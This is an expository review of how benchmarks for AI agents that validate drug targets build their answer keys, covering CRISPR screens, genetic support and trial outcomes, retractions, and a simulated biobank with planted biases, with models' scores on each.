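Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model, scored 0.157 against 0.133 for the count. The two had nearly the same share of hits, so most of Gemini's advantage came from ordering its list better and naming fewer genes that act in the opposite direction. Many of the 334 entries come from the same publication or even the same screen, so the gap is less certain than it would be with 334 independent entries.

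The count works because some genes are hits in many screens. Almost any cell grows poorly without its ribosomes, so RPS8 is a safe guess for any growth screen. The baseline was strongest on growth screens. Hits in infection screens and screens of molecular outputs depend more on the particular cells and conditions, and both the baseline and the models did worse on those.

Biomni, the agent with biomedical tools, scored below the count. It ran on Claude 4, an older model than the others in the table, so the result doesn't show whether the tools helped or hurt.

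### What replicates say about the highest reachable score

A score of 0.157 is low against the maximum of 1, but no method could reach 1, because an exact repeat of a screen produces a somewhat different list of hits. De Brouwer and colleagues estimated how high a score is achievable from 32 screens that appeared to be technical replicates (repeats of the same protocol), using the top genes of one replicate as the prediction for the other. These predictions scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro's on the same screens. The model therefore fell well short of the achievable score, but by much less than a comparison with 1 suggests.

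The replicate score is only a rough ceiling, and probably too low. ORCS does not mark replicates, so the team inferred them from matching descriptions, and any mismatched pairs would have lowered the agreement. Noise in both replicates also lowers their agreement, whereas a model that predicted every gene's true effect would lose accuracy only from the noise in the replicate it was scored against. In the simplest case, where each replicate is the truth plus independent noise, two replicates that correlate at 0.64 would each correlate with the truth at √0.64 = 0.80.

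Replicates can also agree because they share a mistake. If a guide cuts in the wrong place, it will do so in every repeat that uses the same library, and the false hit will look perfectly reproducible. Screens that differ in their methods reveal more of these errors, and they agree less:

- Dempster and colleagues found that, on average, 48% of the genes that either institute considered necessary for a cell line were on both institutes' lists. Correcting for systematic differences between the laboratories raised this to 59%. The guide library and the length of the experiment explained most of the disagreement.
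- *Optimised metrics for CRISPR-KO screens with second-generation gRNA libraries* compared hits from four sets of guides at the same thresholds. Any two sets agreed on 55% to 60% of them.
- *A simplified transposon mutagenesis method to perform phenotypic forward genetic screens* cites three published screens for resistance to the drug vemurafenib in the same cell line. Together they named 34 candidate genes, and only NF1 was in all three.

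An agent that matched one laboratory's labels almost perfectly would reproduce some of that laboratory's errors. On a validation benchmark, a score above the limit set by agreement between replicate screens would be a reason to check for data leakage.

### Why a non-hit is weak evidence against a claim

A typical screen also misses about 20% of the genes its cells need, according to an estimate from 659 screens of cancer cell lines in *Recovering false negatives in CRISPR fitness screens with JLOE* (Dede and Hart, 2023). Results were least repeatable for genes with low activity.

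How much a screen's missed effects matter for a benchmark depends on how the benchmark's makers choose the negatives. Suppose a screen misses 20% of true effects and almost never produces false ones. If 10% of genes truly affect growth, a randomly chosen non-hit has about a 2% chance of being a real effect that the screen missed (0.02 / 0.92), which is tolerable. But a useful negative should be a claim that a scientist would take seriously. If half of such claims are true, the chance that a non-hit is a real effect rises to about 17% (0.1 / 0.6). More plausible negatives are therefore more likely to be mislabeled, and an agent that correctly accepts the mislabeled claims will have a higher measured Type I error rate.

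This calculation covers only effects that the screen could have detected. A gene may have no effect in one cell line because the cells don't use it or because a related gene compensates, yet still matter in patients. The ZAP70 and RAB39A claims that POPPER tested belong to TargetVal, a set of claims whose ground truth also comes from a screen, in this case one that measured interleukin-2 production. A non-hit in that screen is much better evidence that RAB39A had no detectable effect in the experiment than that it does not regulate interleukin-2.

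### Well-cited screens are easier to predict

Gemini 3 Pro did better on older screens. When De Brouwer and colleagues analysed its scores by publication year, citation count and type of trait together, citation count explained most of the apparent effect of age. They regard this as consistent with memorisation, since people write more about highly cited screens, so the findings are more likely to be in the training data.

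Other explanations are possible. Well-cited screens may be cleaner than others or concern better-understood biology, and either would make their hits easier to work out. A model also could not learn a full list of hits from titles and abstracts. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* examined 15 CRISPR studies with 9,268 hit genes between them and found only 18 of those genes in the studies' titles and abstracts. A model could remember the few genes named there, which would help because the top positions count most, but it would have to get the rest from full texts, data tables or general knowledge.

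The 19 newest screens don't settle the matter either. Gemini's score was 29% lower on these screens than on the main test set, which could mean that it had less to remember. But the gene-frequency baseline, which uses no information from papers about the test screens, fell by 33%, so much of Gemini's drop probably reflects the different mix of traits. Nineteen screens is also a very small sample. An optimised prompt slightly lowered the score of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the main test set but raised it from 0.091 to 0.140 on the newest screens.

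### What prediction can teach about validation

AssayBench scores predictions that a model makes from a description. The model gets no measurements to analyse and never has to reject a claim, so a high score is not evidence that it can validate a target hypothesis.

That guess is a useful baseline for validation benchmarks whose labels come from screens. Benchmark makers can credit the analysis with only the improvement over the same model's score without the data. They can also run the gene-frequency count on their claims. If the positives are hits and the negatives are random genes, an agent could score well by accepting every gene that cells generally need. Choosing negatives that were hits in other screens about as often as the positives would remove this shortcut.

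*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with newer models, comes closer to validation because it gives the models some of the screen results. The models chose genes from 20 held-out screens in ten rounds of 100, and were told after each round which choices were hits. GPT-5.6 Sol found 4.81 times as many hits as random choice would, compared with 2.87 times for choosing genes by their number of past hits. Genes that nearly all cells need made up 99.1% of the hits found by the past-hits method but only 29.6% of those found by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's choices reflected information about the individual screens.

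It is less clear how much the models learned from the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as expected by chance with the results of earlier rounds and 4.38 times as many without them, so most of its success came from what it knew beforehand. Some of the feedback was probably wrong. Edwards and colleagues treated the published label as the true outcome, so when the original screen had missed a real regulator, the feedback marked it as a failure. *PRINCIPIA* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) also scored gene choices on single screens and treated the published label as the true outcome.

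Gemini could have learned more from the results than it did. Edwards and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,349 earlier screens, partly by rewarding it for hits that it could find only by using results from earlier rounds. When this network took over from Gemini after three rounds, the two together found 5.67 times as many hits as expected by chance. Some of the gain may come from patterns the network had learned in its training screens. But in one screen for genes that control an inflammation signal, the network's fourth batch contained 11 hits when it could see the results of earlier batches and 7 when it could not.

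## Clinical trials, human genetics and retractions as ground truth

A screen can show what a gene does in a dish, but a drug company needs to know what will happen in patients. Benchmark builders who want answers about patients can turn to the human record: past drug trials, inherited variants, expert opinion and the published literature. This record offers five labels for a target hypothesis:

- Trial entry: someone has begun testing a drug against the target in people with the disease.
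- Drug success: such a drug has worked, which in practice usually means that regulators approved it and it went on sale.
- Genetic support: people with certain inherited variants in or near the gene have the disease, or a similar trait, more or less often than other people.
- Expert endorsement: a specialist has looked at the evidence and accepts the claim.
- Retraction: a journal has withdrawn the paper that made the claim. The claim then counts as false, and a claim from a paper that still stands counts as true.

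All five go along with the truth to some degree, but each gets some claims wrong in both directions.

| Label | A true claim that it counts as false | A false claim that it counts as true |
|---|---|---|
| Trial entry | Blocking PCSK9 lowers LDL cholesterol. This was just as true before the first trial. | Blocking BACE1 slows Alzheimer's disease in people with symptoms. Several drugs reached late trials, and none slowed the disease. |
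| Drug success | Blocking the CGRP receptor treats migraine. An early drug, telcagepant, worked in trials, but its maker dropped it over signs of liver damage. Later drugs succeeded. | Blocking HMGCR treats type 2 diabetes. A commercial database lists HMGCR among the targets of approved diabetes drugs, but the drugs that block it are statins, which lower cholesterol. |
| Genetic support | Blocking PTGS2 relieves the pain of a sprained ankle. A sprain has no inherited cause to find. | Blocking LDLR lowers LDL cholesterol. Variants in this gene do affect cholesterol, but disabling the gene raises it. |
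| Expert endorsement | Blocking ADRB1 prolongs life in heart failure. Doctors long avoided giving beta-blockers to these patients, until trials in the 1990s showed that the drugs save lives. | Blocking PBK kills cancer cells. Researchers credited PBK with the effect of the drug OTS964, which actually acts on CDK11. |
| Retraction | Blocking BCL2 kills some leukaemia cells, if the claim comes from a review that a journal withdrew for plagiarism. | Breast cancer cells need MELK. Later CRISPR experiments contradicted the papers that reported this, but the papers still stand. |

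Some of these errors disappear over time. Trial labels need dates because an answer key based on approvals would have counted the migraine claim as false in 2012 but would count it as true today. Other errors are permanent. For example, genetic studies will never find an inherited cause for a sprained ankle.

### Where the factor of 2.6 comes from

Genetic support has the best evidence behind it. The estimate that it makes a drug mechanism 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to launch comes from Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They computed it in four steps:

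1. They took 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database of drug programmes, and noted the furthest phase that each pair had reached.
2. They collected 81,939 pairs of a gene and a trait from genome-wide association studies, catalogues of rare inherited diseases and similar sources.
3. They matched the two lists. A drug pair had genetic support if the same gene appeared with a trait at least 0.8 similar to the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how close two terms are in a medical vocabulary. This was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%.
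4. Among the 13,022 pairs in the analysis that had entered human trials, they compared how often the two groups reached launch.

The result is a ratio called relative success:

relative success = (share of supported pairs that reached launch) / (share of unsupported pairs that reached launch).

The software package *ct-validation* repeats this calculation and gives the published ratio as 2.63 (95% confidence interval 2.31 to 3.00). By stage, the published ratios are 1.08 from phase I to II, 1.57 from phase II to III and 1.28 from phase III to approval. Their product is only about 2.2 because each comparison leaves out a different set of pairs still in development. Genetic support makes the most difference after phase I, which mainly tests safety. The later phases test whether the drug works, so a wrong target would show there.

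Two other findings suggest that genetics helps identify causal genes. The ratio rises with confidence that a variant acts through the gene, and it reaches 3.7 for rare inherited diseases, where the causal gene is usually clear. Minikel and colleagues also found less genetic support for targets such as PTGS2, whose drugs have many different uses and tend to relieve symptoms.

The analysis is retrospective, however, and most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programme had begun. According to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, earlier analyses of this kind left it unclear how much genetic support would raise the odds for a programme that started with it. King, Davis and Degner (2019) provide some evidence on this point in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* They tested whether genetic evidence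 predicts later approvals and found that it did for genes behind rare inherited diseases.

### Why a ratio cannot label a single claim

Suppose 1,000 pairs enter trials and 7% have genetic support, about the share in Minikel and colleagues' data. If 10% of the unsupported pairs reach launch, a ratio of 2.6 means that 26% of the supported pairs do.

| | Launched | Not launched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
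| Genetic support | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| No genetic support | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| Total | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the supported pairs fail, and 93 of the 111 launched pairs have no genetic support. A benchmark answer key based on genetic support would therefore differ from the launch record on 145 pairs (52 supported pairs that failed and 93 launched pairs without support). A key that marked every claim false would differ on only 111. The ratio is still very useful to a company with many candidates, because choosing the supported ones would more than double its success rate, but it doesn't show which of them will succeed.

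The ratio also covers only targets that reached trials, and most genes with an association never get that far. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of 19 genes behind inherited forms of diabetes are targets of launched drugs. The same is true of only 1 of 217 other genes that association studies had linked to the disease by 2020, and 2 of 645 genes from newer studies. A benchmark that counted all these genes as positives might therefore be wrong about most of them. But it could not count the genes without launched drugs as negatives either, because hardly anyone has tried them as targets. Across all diseases, companies have taken only about 1.1% of genetically supported pairs into trials.

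The matching also creates false labels. Minikel and colleagues ignored the direction of genetic effects because most of their data sets do not record it, so their labels cannot distinguish blocking LDLR from boosting it. They also kept every listed target of each drug. If a drug with several targets reaches the market, all of them count as successes, even if only one treats the disease. Restricting the analysis to drugs with a single target gave very similar results, so these extra targets hardly affect the average. They would matter much more in an answer key, where an agent would lose credit for correctly rejecting targets that don't treat the disease. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* reduces this problem by linking each drug only to the target that curators believe is responsible for its effect.

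Doubtful labels can be common. Pharmaprojects listed 25 targets of approved drugs for diabetes. Minikel and colleagues checked them by hand and removed seven, including HMGCR, because they doubted whether the drug or the target was relevant to type 2 diabetes.

The choice of trial records matters even more. *ct-validation* combined the same open genetic evidence with three sets of trial records. The ratio was 2.65 with the commercial database, 2.92 with a single curated public source and only 1.52 with a table that pooled several public sources. Most of the drop came from the records of each drug's indications. When the package took these from one broad collection of trials, 36% of pairs counted as approved, compared with 14% for the curated source. Some of the extra approvals are probably wrong, since only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval.

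Pooling also reversed the ranking of the two kinds of genetic evidence. With the commercial records, rare disease-causing variants from the ClinVar database had a ratio of 4.39, and common variants from association studies had a ratio of 1.94. With the pooled records, the ratios were 1.18 and 1.64. An agent that gave more weight to rare variants, as most geneticists would, could score lower on a benchmark that used the pooled labels.

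### When genetics is both the evidence and the answer

An agent that accepts a claim whenever a genetic database links the gene to the disease would accept 70 of the 1,000 pairs above. If the answer key is genetic support from the same database, the agent has a power of 100% and a Type I error rate of 0%. If the key is whether a drug was launched for the pair, the same 70 verdicts give a power of 16% (18 of 111) and a Type I error rate of 6% (52 of 889). The perfect score shows only that the agent can look up database entries. It comes from circular ground truth, in which the evidence the agent uses also determines whether its verdict counts as correct.

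Real cases are harder to spot, because different databases may include the same people. UK Biobank data feed into several of the genetic sources that Minikel and colleagues used. If a benchmark takes its labels from such a source and gives the agent UK Biobank data to analyse, the labels and the agent's analysis rest on the same volunteers. An association that arose by chance in this group will then appear in both, and the match will look like a replication.

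An agent can also look up either kind of label on a public platform such as Open Targets, which collects evidence linking targets to diseases, including genetic associations and records of known drugs. Many general biomedical agents can query dozens of databases, so a benchmark builder who takes the answer key from a public source needs to block that source in the harness.

A benchmark can avoid this circularity by taking its labels from a different kind of evidence than the agent uses. For the ZAP70 claim in POPPER, for example, the label came from a laboratory screen, while the agent's strongest evidence came from rare variants in people. The 2.6 estimate is also largely free of circularity, since it compares genetics with trial outcomes. The two would not be independent if companies had chosen their targets because of the genetics, but Minikel and colleagues cite only a few such programmes,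 mostly for rare inherited diseases.

### What TigerAI, TargetBench and TRIAGE count as correct

Three recent evaluations of AI systems take their labels from clinical trials, human genetics or retractions. In *TigerAI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 produce genetic evidence for 13,022 target-disease pairs and tested how well it separated clinical success from failure. GPT-5's evidence was at least as informative as the evidence that human experts had curated, and it covered many more pairs. The 13,022 pairs are very likely the ones in the phase I analysis by Minikel and colleagues, which has exactly the same number.

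GPT-5 may have achieved this by bringing together genetic findings that the curators missed. Its ratings may also reflect training text about which drugs succeeded. Texts about PCSK9 discuss the genetics and the approved drugs side by side, so a strong rating for the genetic evidence may reflect both. Ratings with this bias would predict past launches very well but be no help with a new target. The human curators matched databases by fixed rules, so knowledge of a launch was much less likely to affect their evidence. It would help to check how many of the associations GPT-5 reported are in the genetic databases. Performing as well as the experts is also a modest standard for judging single claims, since their evidence has the limits described above.

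TargetBench, the ranking benchmark from the drug company Insilico Medicine, uses entry into clinical trials as ground truth. Its main score depends on how many known clinical targets appear at the top of a system's list. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its own model, TargetPro, reached 71.6% precision among its top-ranked genes across 38 diseases. This was 1.7 to 5.5 times the score of leading approaches based on language models, which implies that they scored about 13% to 42%.

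The comparison favours TargetPro because it was trained on clinical-stage targets (Insilico Medicine, 2025), the same kind of target that the benchmark counts as correct. The general language models had no such training. The result shows that TargetPro is good at recognising genes that resemble the ones companies have already tried. BACE1 would count as a correct answer for Alzheimer's disease because drugs against it reached clinical trials, even though they failed.

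Picking well-studied genes can be enough to recover many known drug targets. *A Dual-Axis Vulnerability Profile Framework for Disease–Gene Bipartite Networks* includes a model-free baseline that ranks genes by their number of links in a gene–disease network. Eight of its top ten genes had records as drug targets, compared with 15.8% of genes overall. The ten included TP53, TNF and IL6, which are among the most studied genes. The results are not comparable with those from TargetBench, which tests for targets in a particular disease, as this baseline's test did not. But a benchmark that scores the recovery of known targets should report a link-count baseline alongside its models' results.

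TargetBench also evaluates new candidates, which have no trial record. Insilico Medicine reports that 95.7% of TargetPro's novel candidates have a known three-dimensional structure and 86.5% are druggable. These figures indicate whether chemists could make a drug against the protein, but a druggable protein may have no effect on the disease.

Xing's *TRIAGE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the third system, which comes closer to validation. One agent proposes targets and two others try to refute them, one by searching for evidence and the other by simulating what happens when the target changes. The benchmarks come from past trial outcomes and public biomedical databases, so a rejection counts as correct if it agrees with a past failure or a database record.

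Past trial failures provide some information about targets. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that stopped trials have less genetic support than other trials (odds ratio 0.73), although many trials stop for reasons unrelated to biology. These failures are difficult for TRIAGE to use because its evidence agent searches existing knowledge, which includes many articles about well-known failures. An agent that finds the report of a failed trial refutes the claim correctly, but this does not show that it could have predicted the failure before the trial.

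### Retracted cancer claims and the expert who scored them

*Agent-Driven Validation of Oncology Therapeutic Targets* compares claims from retracted papers with claims from papers that have not been retracted. A biomedical agent analyzed each of 31 claims about a gene and a cancer in one round, from a single prompt. A domain expert then checked and scored the work. Together, the agent and expert validated 2 of the 17 claims from retracted papers (11.8%) and 9 of the 14 others (64.3%). If retraction is used as the ground truth, the first percentage is the Type I error rate and the second is the power.

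The abstract describes the non-retracted targets as "17-fold more likely" to pass, but their pass rate was 5.5 times that of the retracted ones (64.3% against 11.8%). The odds ratio is also below 17. The odds of passing were 9 to 5 for the non-retracted claims and 2 to 15 for the retracted ones, which gives a ratio of 13.5. A statistical model that adjusts for other factors could produce a 17, but readers will take "17-fold more likely" to mean a ratio of rates. With so few claims, the 5.5 is also very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 21.

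The abstract lists "WRN in microsatellite stable cancer" among the targets that replicated, which is puzzling because the cancers known to need the WRN gene are microsatellite unstable, as Orcholski, Laterreur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Anticipating on-target resistance to WRN inhibitors in microsatellite unstable cancers*. Microsatellites are short repeated stretches of DNA that become unstable when a cell loses one of its systems for repairing copying errors. *Synthetic lethality in cancer therapy*, a review of this kind of dependency, also covers WRN drugs that act on unstable tumours. It reports that a more specific marker, the expansion of certain repeats, predicts the response to one of these drugs almost perfectly.

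The most likely explanation is a wording mistake in the abstract. If the wording is accurate, either the agent made a surprising discovery or the expert approved a claim that named the wrong patient group. A company that followed the claim as written would test its drug in patients whose tumours probably do not need WRN.

WRN may also be a circular test. Researchers discovered the dependency partly by using large public screens of cancer cell lines. If the agent analysed the same screens, it repeated the discovery, which is a useful check on the original analysis but not independent evidence for the target. Retracted claims that came from a single laboratory's experiments would not have this advantage, and that alone could widen the gap between the two groups.

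The abstract does not mention blinding, so the expert may have known which papers were retracted. Someone who knows that a paper was retracted may be stricter with a borderline analysis, which could easily affect the result. If this knowledge changed two scores in each group, the counts without it would have been 7 of 14 and 4 of 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hiding the source of each claim and having a second expert score the same analyses would remove most of this doubt.

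The agent's model may also have learned of the retraction in training, which would give it a reliable hint about the expected verdict. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots about the findings of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o recognised the retraction in about half of its answers, Grok 3 in about a third and DeepSeek-V3 in none. None of them described any of 20 valid papers as retracted. All three models came out in February 2025 or earlier, and a newer model, or one with a search tool, may recognise more retractions.

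Even a perfectly blind comparison would leave the question of what a retraction means. *Recent trends*, a study of retractions in cancer research, lists 29 reasons for them, from plagiarism and fake peer review to results that nobody could reproduce. Three notices show the range:

- A journal withdrew a review of cancer targets because much of the text came from earlier articles, as its notice, *Retracted* (2020), explains. Copying has no bearing on whether the claims are true.
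- Aftimos, Wiedig and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential use of protein kinase inhibitors potentiates their toxicity to melanoma cells*, lost their paper because it used the same images for different experiments. The journal no longer trusted the data, which removes the evidence for the claim but is not evidence against it.
- The authors of a paper on SLCO4A1-AS1, a gene they had linked to the growth of lung cancer, requested its retraction themselves. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2023), the study design could not provide enough results to support the argument, so the conclusions were invalid.

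The third notice comes closest to stating that a claim is false, but even in this case the gene may promote lung cancer. The right verdict on the evidence in the notice is "undetermined". An agent that analysed better data and accepted the claim might be correct, but a benchmark that used retraction as ground truth would still record a Type I error.

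## Simulated biobanks in which the true causes are known

Answer keys built from screens, trials or published papers all contain wrong labels, and nobody knows exactly which. A simulation avoids this problem because its makers choose the causes of the disease before generating any data. They have a complete list of the causal proteins and another of the proteins they made to look causal. No study of real patients can supply the second list. For example, blocking BACE1 failed as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, but nobody can name every other protein that is correlated with the disease without causing it.

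Simulations also let researchers check what an agent would have seen if it had run a different experiment. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) used 60 artificial 20-gene networks, each with a hidden fault such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could change genes and observe three traits, then had to name the fault and repair the traits. On the 20 medium-difficulty networks, Claude Opus 4.6 made every repair but named the fault correctly in only 55% of cases.

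Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault and experiment and found that the available experiments could identify the cause in 53 of the 60 networks. Where experiments could rule out a rival explanation, seven models obtained such evidence in 91% of their runs, but named the right fault in only 30% of those. The models' main difficulty was using the evidence, which nobody could have checked with living cells.

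### From a hidden model to 54,000 participants

DrugTargetWorld applies the same idea to drug targets. Margolis and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, released it in October 2026. It generates simulated biobanks, which are collections of genetic, molecular and health data on large groups of people. Each simulated biobank is called a world, and the program builds it in five steps:

1. It draws a hidden causal model, which sets the type of heart disease, the proteins that drive it, and the direction and size of their effects.
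2. It creates 54,000 participants, each with an age, a sex, a weight, a smoking status and 8,192 genetic variants.
3. It gives each participant a level for each of 2,941 proteins. The level depends partly on a variant assigned to that protein and partly on background factors and noise.
4. It calculates how severe each participant's disease is.
5. It generates what a doctor could observe, including heart tracings, diagnoses and deaths, and MRI scans for 10,800 of the participants.

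In the simpler worlds, the fourth step uses this formula, whose result the program then puts on a standard scale:

severity = sum of (weight × protein level) over the causal proteins + 0.15 × body mass index + 0.10 × smoking + 0.12 × direct genetic effect + 0.08 × age + noise.

If a causal protein has a weight of 0.4, a participant with one more unit of it has a severity 0.4 higher before rescaling. A negative weight means the protein protects the heart. Proteins outside the causal list do not appear in the sum, so the answer key is exact. Harder worlds add effects that level off at extreme values, as well as interactions between proteins.

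The agent never sees the severity, so it has to construct its own measure of the disease from the scans and records. It then has to work out which proteins drive the disease and whether a drug should raise or lower each one. The task combines nomination with validation because the agent chooses its own candidates. The proteins have labels such as PROT_0412, so knowledge of real proteins doesn't help.

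Margolis and colleagues matched the participants' ages, heart measurements and some genetic patterns to summary figures from a real heart disease study, but designed the causal effects themselves. The evaluation used 20 worlds, of which 19 had between two and six causal proteins and one had none.

### Nine ways to mislead an agent

The program can plant nine biases. Each produces evidence that could mislead a careful analyst, and five of them are central to target validation:

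- Confounding (18 worlds): body weight raises both the level of a protein and the severity of the disease. Heavier people have more of the protein and sicker hearts, but lowering the protein would help nobody.
- Reverse causation (14 worlds): the disease changes the protein. In real patients, damaged heart muscle releases troponin into the blood. Troponin is a good sign of damage, but removing it would not repair the heart.
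- Selection (12 worlds): the disease and the protein both make a scan more likely. Suppose a clinic scans everyone who is ill or has a high level of protein X, and 100 people fall into each of the four possible groups. Among the people scanned, everyone with low X is ill, compared with half of those with high X. Protein X looks protective although it does nothing.
- Pleiotropy (8 worlds): one variant affects the protein and, by a separate route, the disease. Suppose the variant raises the protein by 1 unit and severity by 0.2. Mendelian randomisation divides the second number by the first and credits the protein with an effect of 0.2 per unit, when its true effect is zero.
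- Harmful surrogate (20 worlds): a protein makes the heart look healthier on scans but increases deaths. A drug that raised it would improve the images and shorten patients' lives.

The other four concern measurement and ambiguity. Scanners at different sites distort the images, and exercise reshapes healthy hearts. In five worlds, one site reports a protein in different units. In six worlds, a single variant controls both a causal protein and a harmless one, so genetic data cannot show which of the two is causal.

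Fifteen worlds also contain a causal protein that acts mainly over five years, paired with a harmless protein that tracks the later disease. Margolis and colleagues call both kinds of pair ambiguous, because the biobank data alone do not show which member is the cause.

### Experiments for sale

An agent can resolve some of these ambiguities by buying simulated experiments. A cell perturbation costs $150,000 and gives a noisy reading of a protein's immediate effect. A knockdown costs $400,000 and gives an exact reading of the effect over five years. Both experiments lower the protein to about the level of the bottom 5% of participants and report the change in heart measurements and survival.

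Each agent worked in each world with budgets of $0, $450,000 and $2 million. The $450,000 budget buys either three cell perturbations or one knockdown, so the agent has to decide how much a reliable answer is worth. The largest budget buys five knockdowns. Analysing the biobank is free, but an agent has at most 30 turns and can run one program per turn.

### The 100-point score

| Component | Points | What earns them |
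|---|---|---|
| Target identification | 30 | Naming the causal proteins and no others |
| Causal confidence | 25 | Claiming no more about ambiguous pairs than the evidence supports |
| Direction | 20 | Saying correctly whether a drug should raise or lower each causal protein |
| Bias identification | 15 | Rejecting planted misleading proteins and naming the bias behind each |
| Disease measure | 10 | Constructing a measure that follows the hidden severity |
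| Penalty | −30 | Recommending the harmful surrogate as good for survival |

The target identification score is 30 × recall × precision. If a world has four causal proteins and an agent nominates five proteins, three of them correctly, the agent's recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5, so it scores 30 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 13.5 points. If it nominated 25 proteins that included all four, it would score only 30 × 1 × 0.16 = 4.8 points.

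For each ambiguous pair, an agent gets 25 points if it names the causal protein and has tested that protein in an experiment. It gets up to 17.5 for stating that it cannot tell the two apart, and nothing for choosing one without an experiment, even if the choice is right. The component score is the average over all pairs in the world. An agent with no budget for experiments can therefore score at most 92.5 in total in a world with such pairs. In the two worlds that have causal proteins but no ambiguous pairs, the program rescales the target identification score to 25 points.

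The direction score is 20 times the average credit per causal protein. The agent gets a credit of 1 for the correct direction, 0.5 for "unknown", and 0 for a wrong direction or a protein it missed. The bias identification score is 15 × recall × precision, calculated on the agent's rejections. A rejection counts only if the agent names both the right protein and the right bias.

The score for the disease measure is 10 × (*r* − *b*) / (0.85 − *b*), limited to between 0 and 10, where *r* is the measure's correlation with the hidden severity and *b* is the same correlation for a standard measure taken from the scans. An agent that only reproduces the standard measure scores 0.

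### A submission that scored 81.67

One of the paper's authors directed a language model through a world with three causal proteins and a $2 million budget. The run did not follow the standard protocol, so its score can't be compared with the models' scores, but it illustrates how the components work.

The investigator first built a measure of heart disease from the scans and compared it with all 2,941 proteins. PROT_1858 had the strongest correlation, at 0.40, followed by PROT_1606 at −0.33 and PROT_0700 at −0.32. The genetic data changed this ranking, because variants that raised PROT_1606 or PROT_0700 were also associated with healthier hearts, while the genetic support for PROT_1858 was weaker.

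The investigator then ran four knockdowns for $1.6 million. Lowering PROT_1606 or PROT_0700 damaged the heart and reduced survival. Lowering PROT_1858 or a fourth candidate had no effect. The investigator spent the last $400,000 on knocking down PROT_0531, which had little genetic support but whose level was linked to later disease and death. This knockdown had the largest effect of the five.

The final submission nominated PROT_1606, PROT_0700 and PROT_0531. Lowering them had done harm, so it recommended drugs that raise them.

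| Component | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target identification | 30 | All three causal proteins and no others |
| Causal confidence | 25 | The right protein from each ambiguous pair, tested by knockdown |
| Direction | 20 | All three correct |
| Bias identification | 0 | The right protein rejected for the wrong reason |
| Disease measure | 6.67 | A correlation of about 0.71 with the hidden severity |
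| Total | 81.67 | |

The zero came from PROT_1858. The investigator saw that one variant was linked to both PROT_1606 and PROT_1858, and attributed this to pleiotropy. The true explanation was reverse causation. The variant raised PROT_1606, which made the disease milder, and milder disease lowered PROT_1858. One clue was that the variant had almost no effect on the RNA for PROT_1858, as expected if it did not act on that gene directly.

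PROT_0531 is almost certainly the slow-acting protein in this world, because full marks for confidence required an experiment on it. None of the models in the main evaluation bought such an experiment. The investigator could not see the answers during the run, but a benchmark author has the advantage of knowing that slow-acting proteins exist.

A second human-guided run, in another world, followed the standard protocol, used no experiments, and scored 37.5. Two runs by authors are not a human baseline, and Margolis and colleagues do not present them as one.

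### What the models found and missed

Margolis and colleagues ran nine models in 20 worlds with three budgets each, for a total of 540 episodes. The average score was 14.1, and fewer than half of the episodes scored above zero.

| | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sonnet 5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (of 100) | 39.98 | 35.38 | 21.33 | 12.92 |
| Causal proteins found (recall) | 64% | 64% | 35% | 34% |
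| Nominations that were right (precision) | 68% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Causal confidence (of 25) | 4.26 | 4.19 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| Direction (of 20) | 13.05 | 13.00 | 6.96 | 5.91 |
| Bias identification (of 15) | 2.87 | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Disease measure (of 10) | 7.19 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.21 |

Five smaller open-weight models averaged between 0.81 and 7.41. Anthropic's Opus 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 9.45. Without the disease measure, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points.

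Finding 64% of the causes among 2,941 unnamed proteins is impressive. The leading models also usually chose a sound method. Opus 5 based its nominations mainly on Mendelian randomisation in 57 of 60 episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 50. Haiku 4.5 relied mostly on correlations, and it nominated the misleading protein in half of its episodes in worlds with reverse causation.

No model averaged more than 2.87 of 15 points for bias identification, yet every model nominated the confounding and selection proteins in fewer than 9% of the episodes where these were present. An agent that avoids a misleading protein without mentioning it earns no points for bias identification, so the score reflects how well agents explain misleading evidence more than how often they act on it. A research team needs the explanation because someone will probably propose the strongly correlated protein again.

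The harmful surrogate was the best models' most common false nomination. Opus 5 nominated it in 44 of 60 episodes, which by a rough calculation accounts for about half of that model's false nominations. In 30 of those 44 episodes, Opus 5 labelled it harmful to survival, which avoided the penalty but still counted as an error.

That rule is debatable. The benchmark counts a protein as causal only if it changes the hidden severity. The surrogate does not change severity, but it does cause deaths. By the simulator's formula, a knockdown cuts the death rate by about half for someone with an average level of the protein. An agent that proposed a drug to lower it would be recommending a treatment that saves lives, but the program would score the nomination as false because the benchmark's makers defined the disease by hidden severity alone.

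### Why more money made no visible difference

With a $2 million budget, Opus 5 scored 0.13 points higher on average than with no budget, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.07 points higher. The confidence intervals extend roughly 9 or 10 points in each direction, so the budget could still produce a useful gain or a loss.

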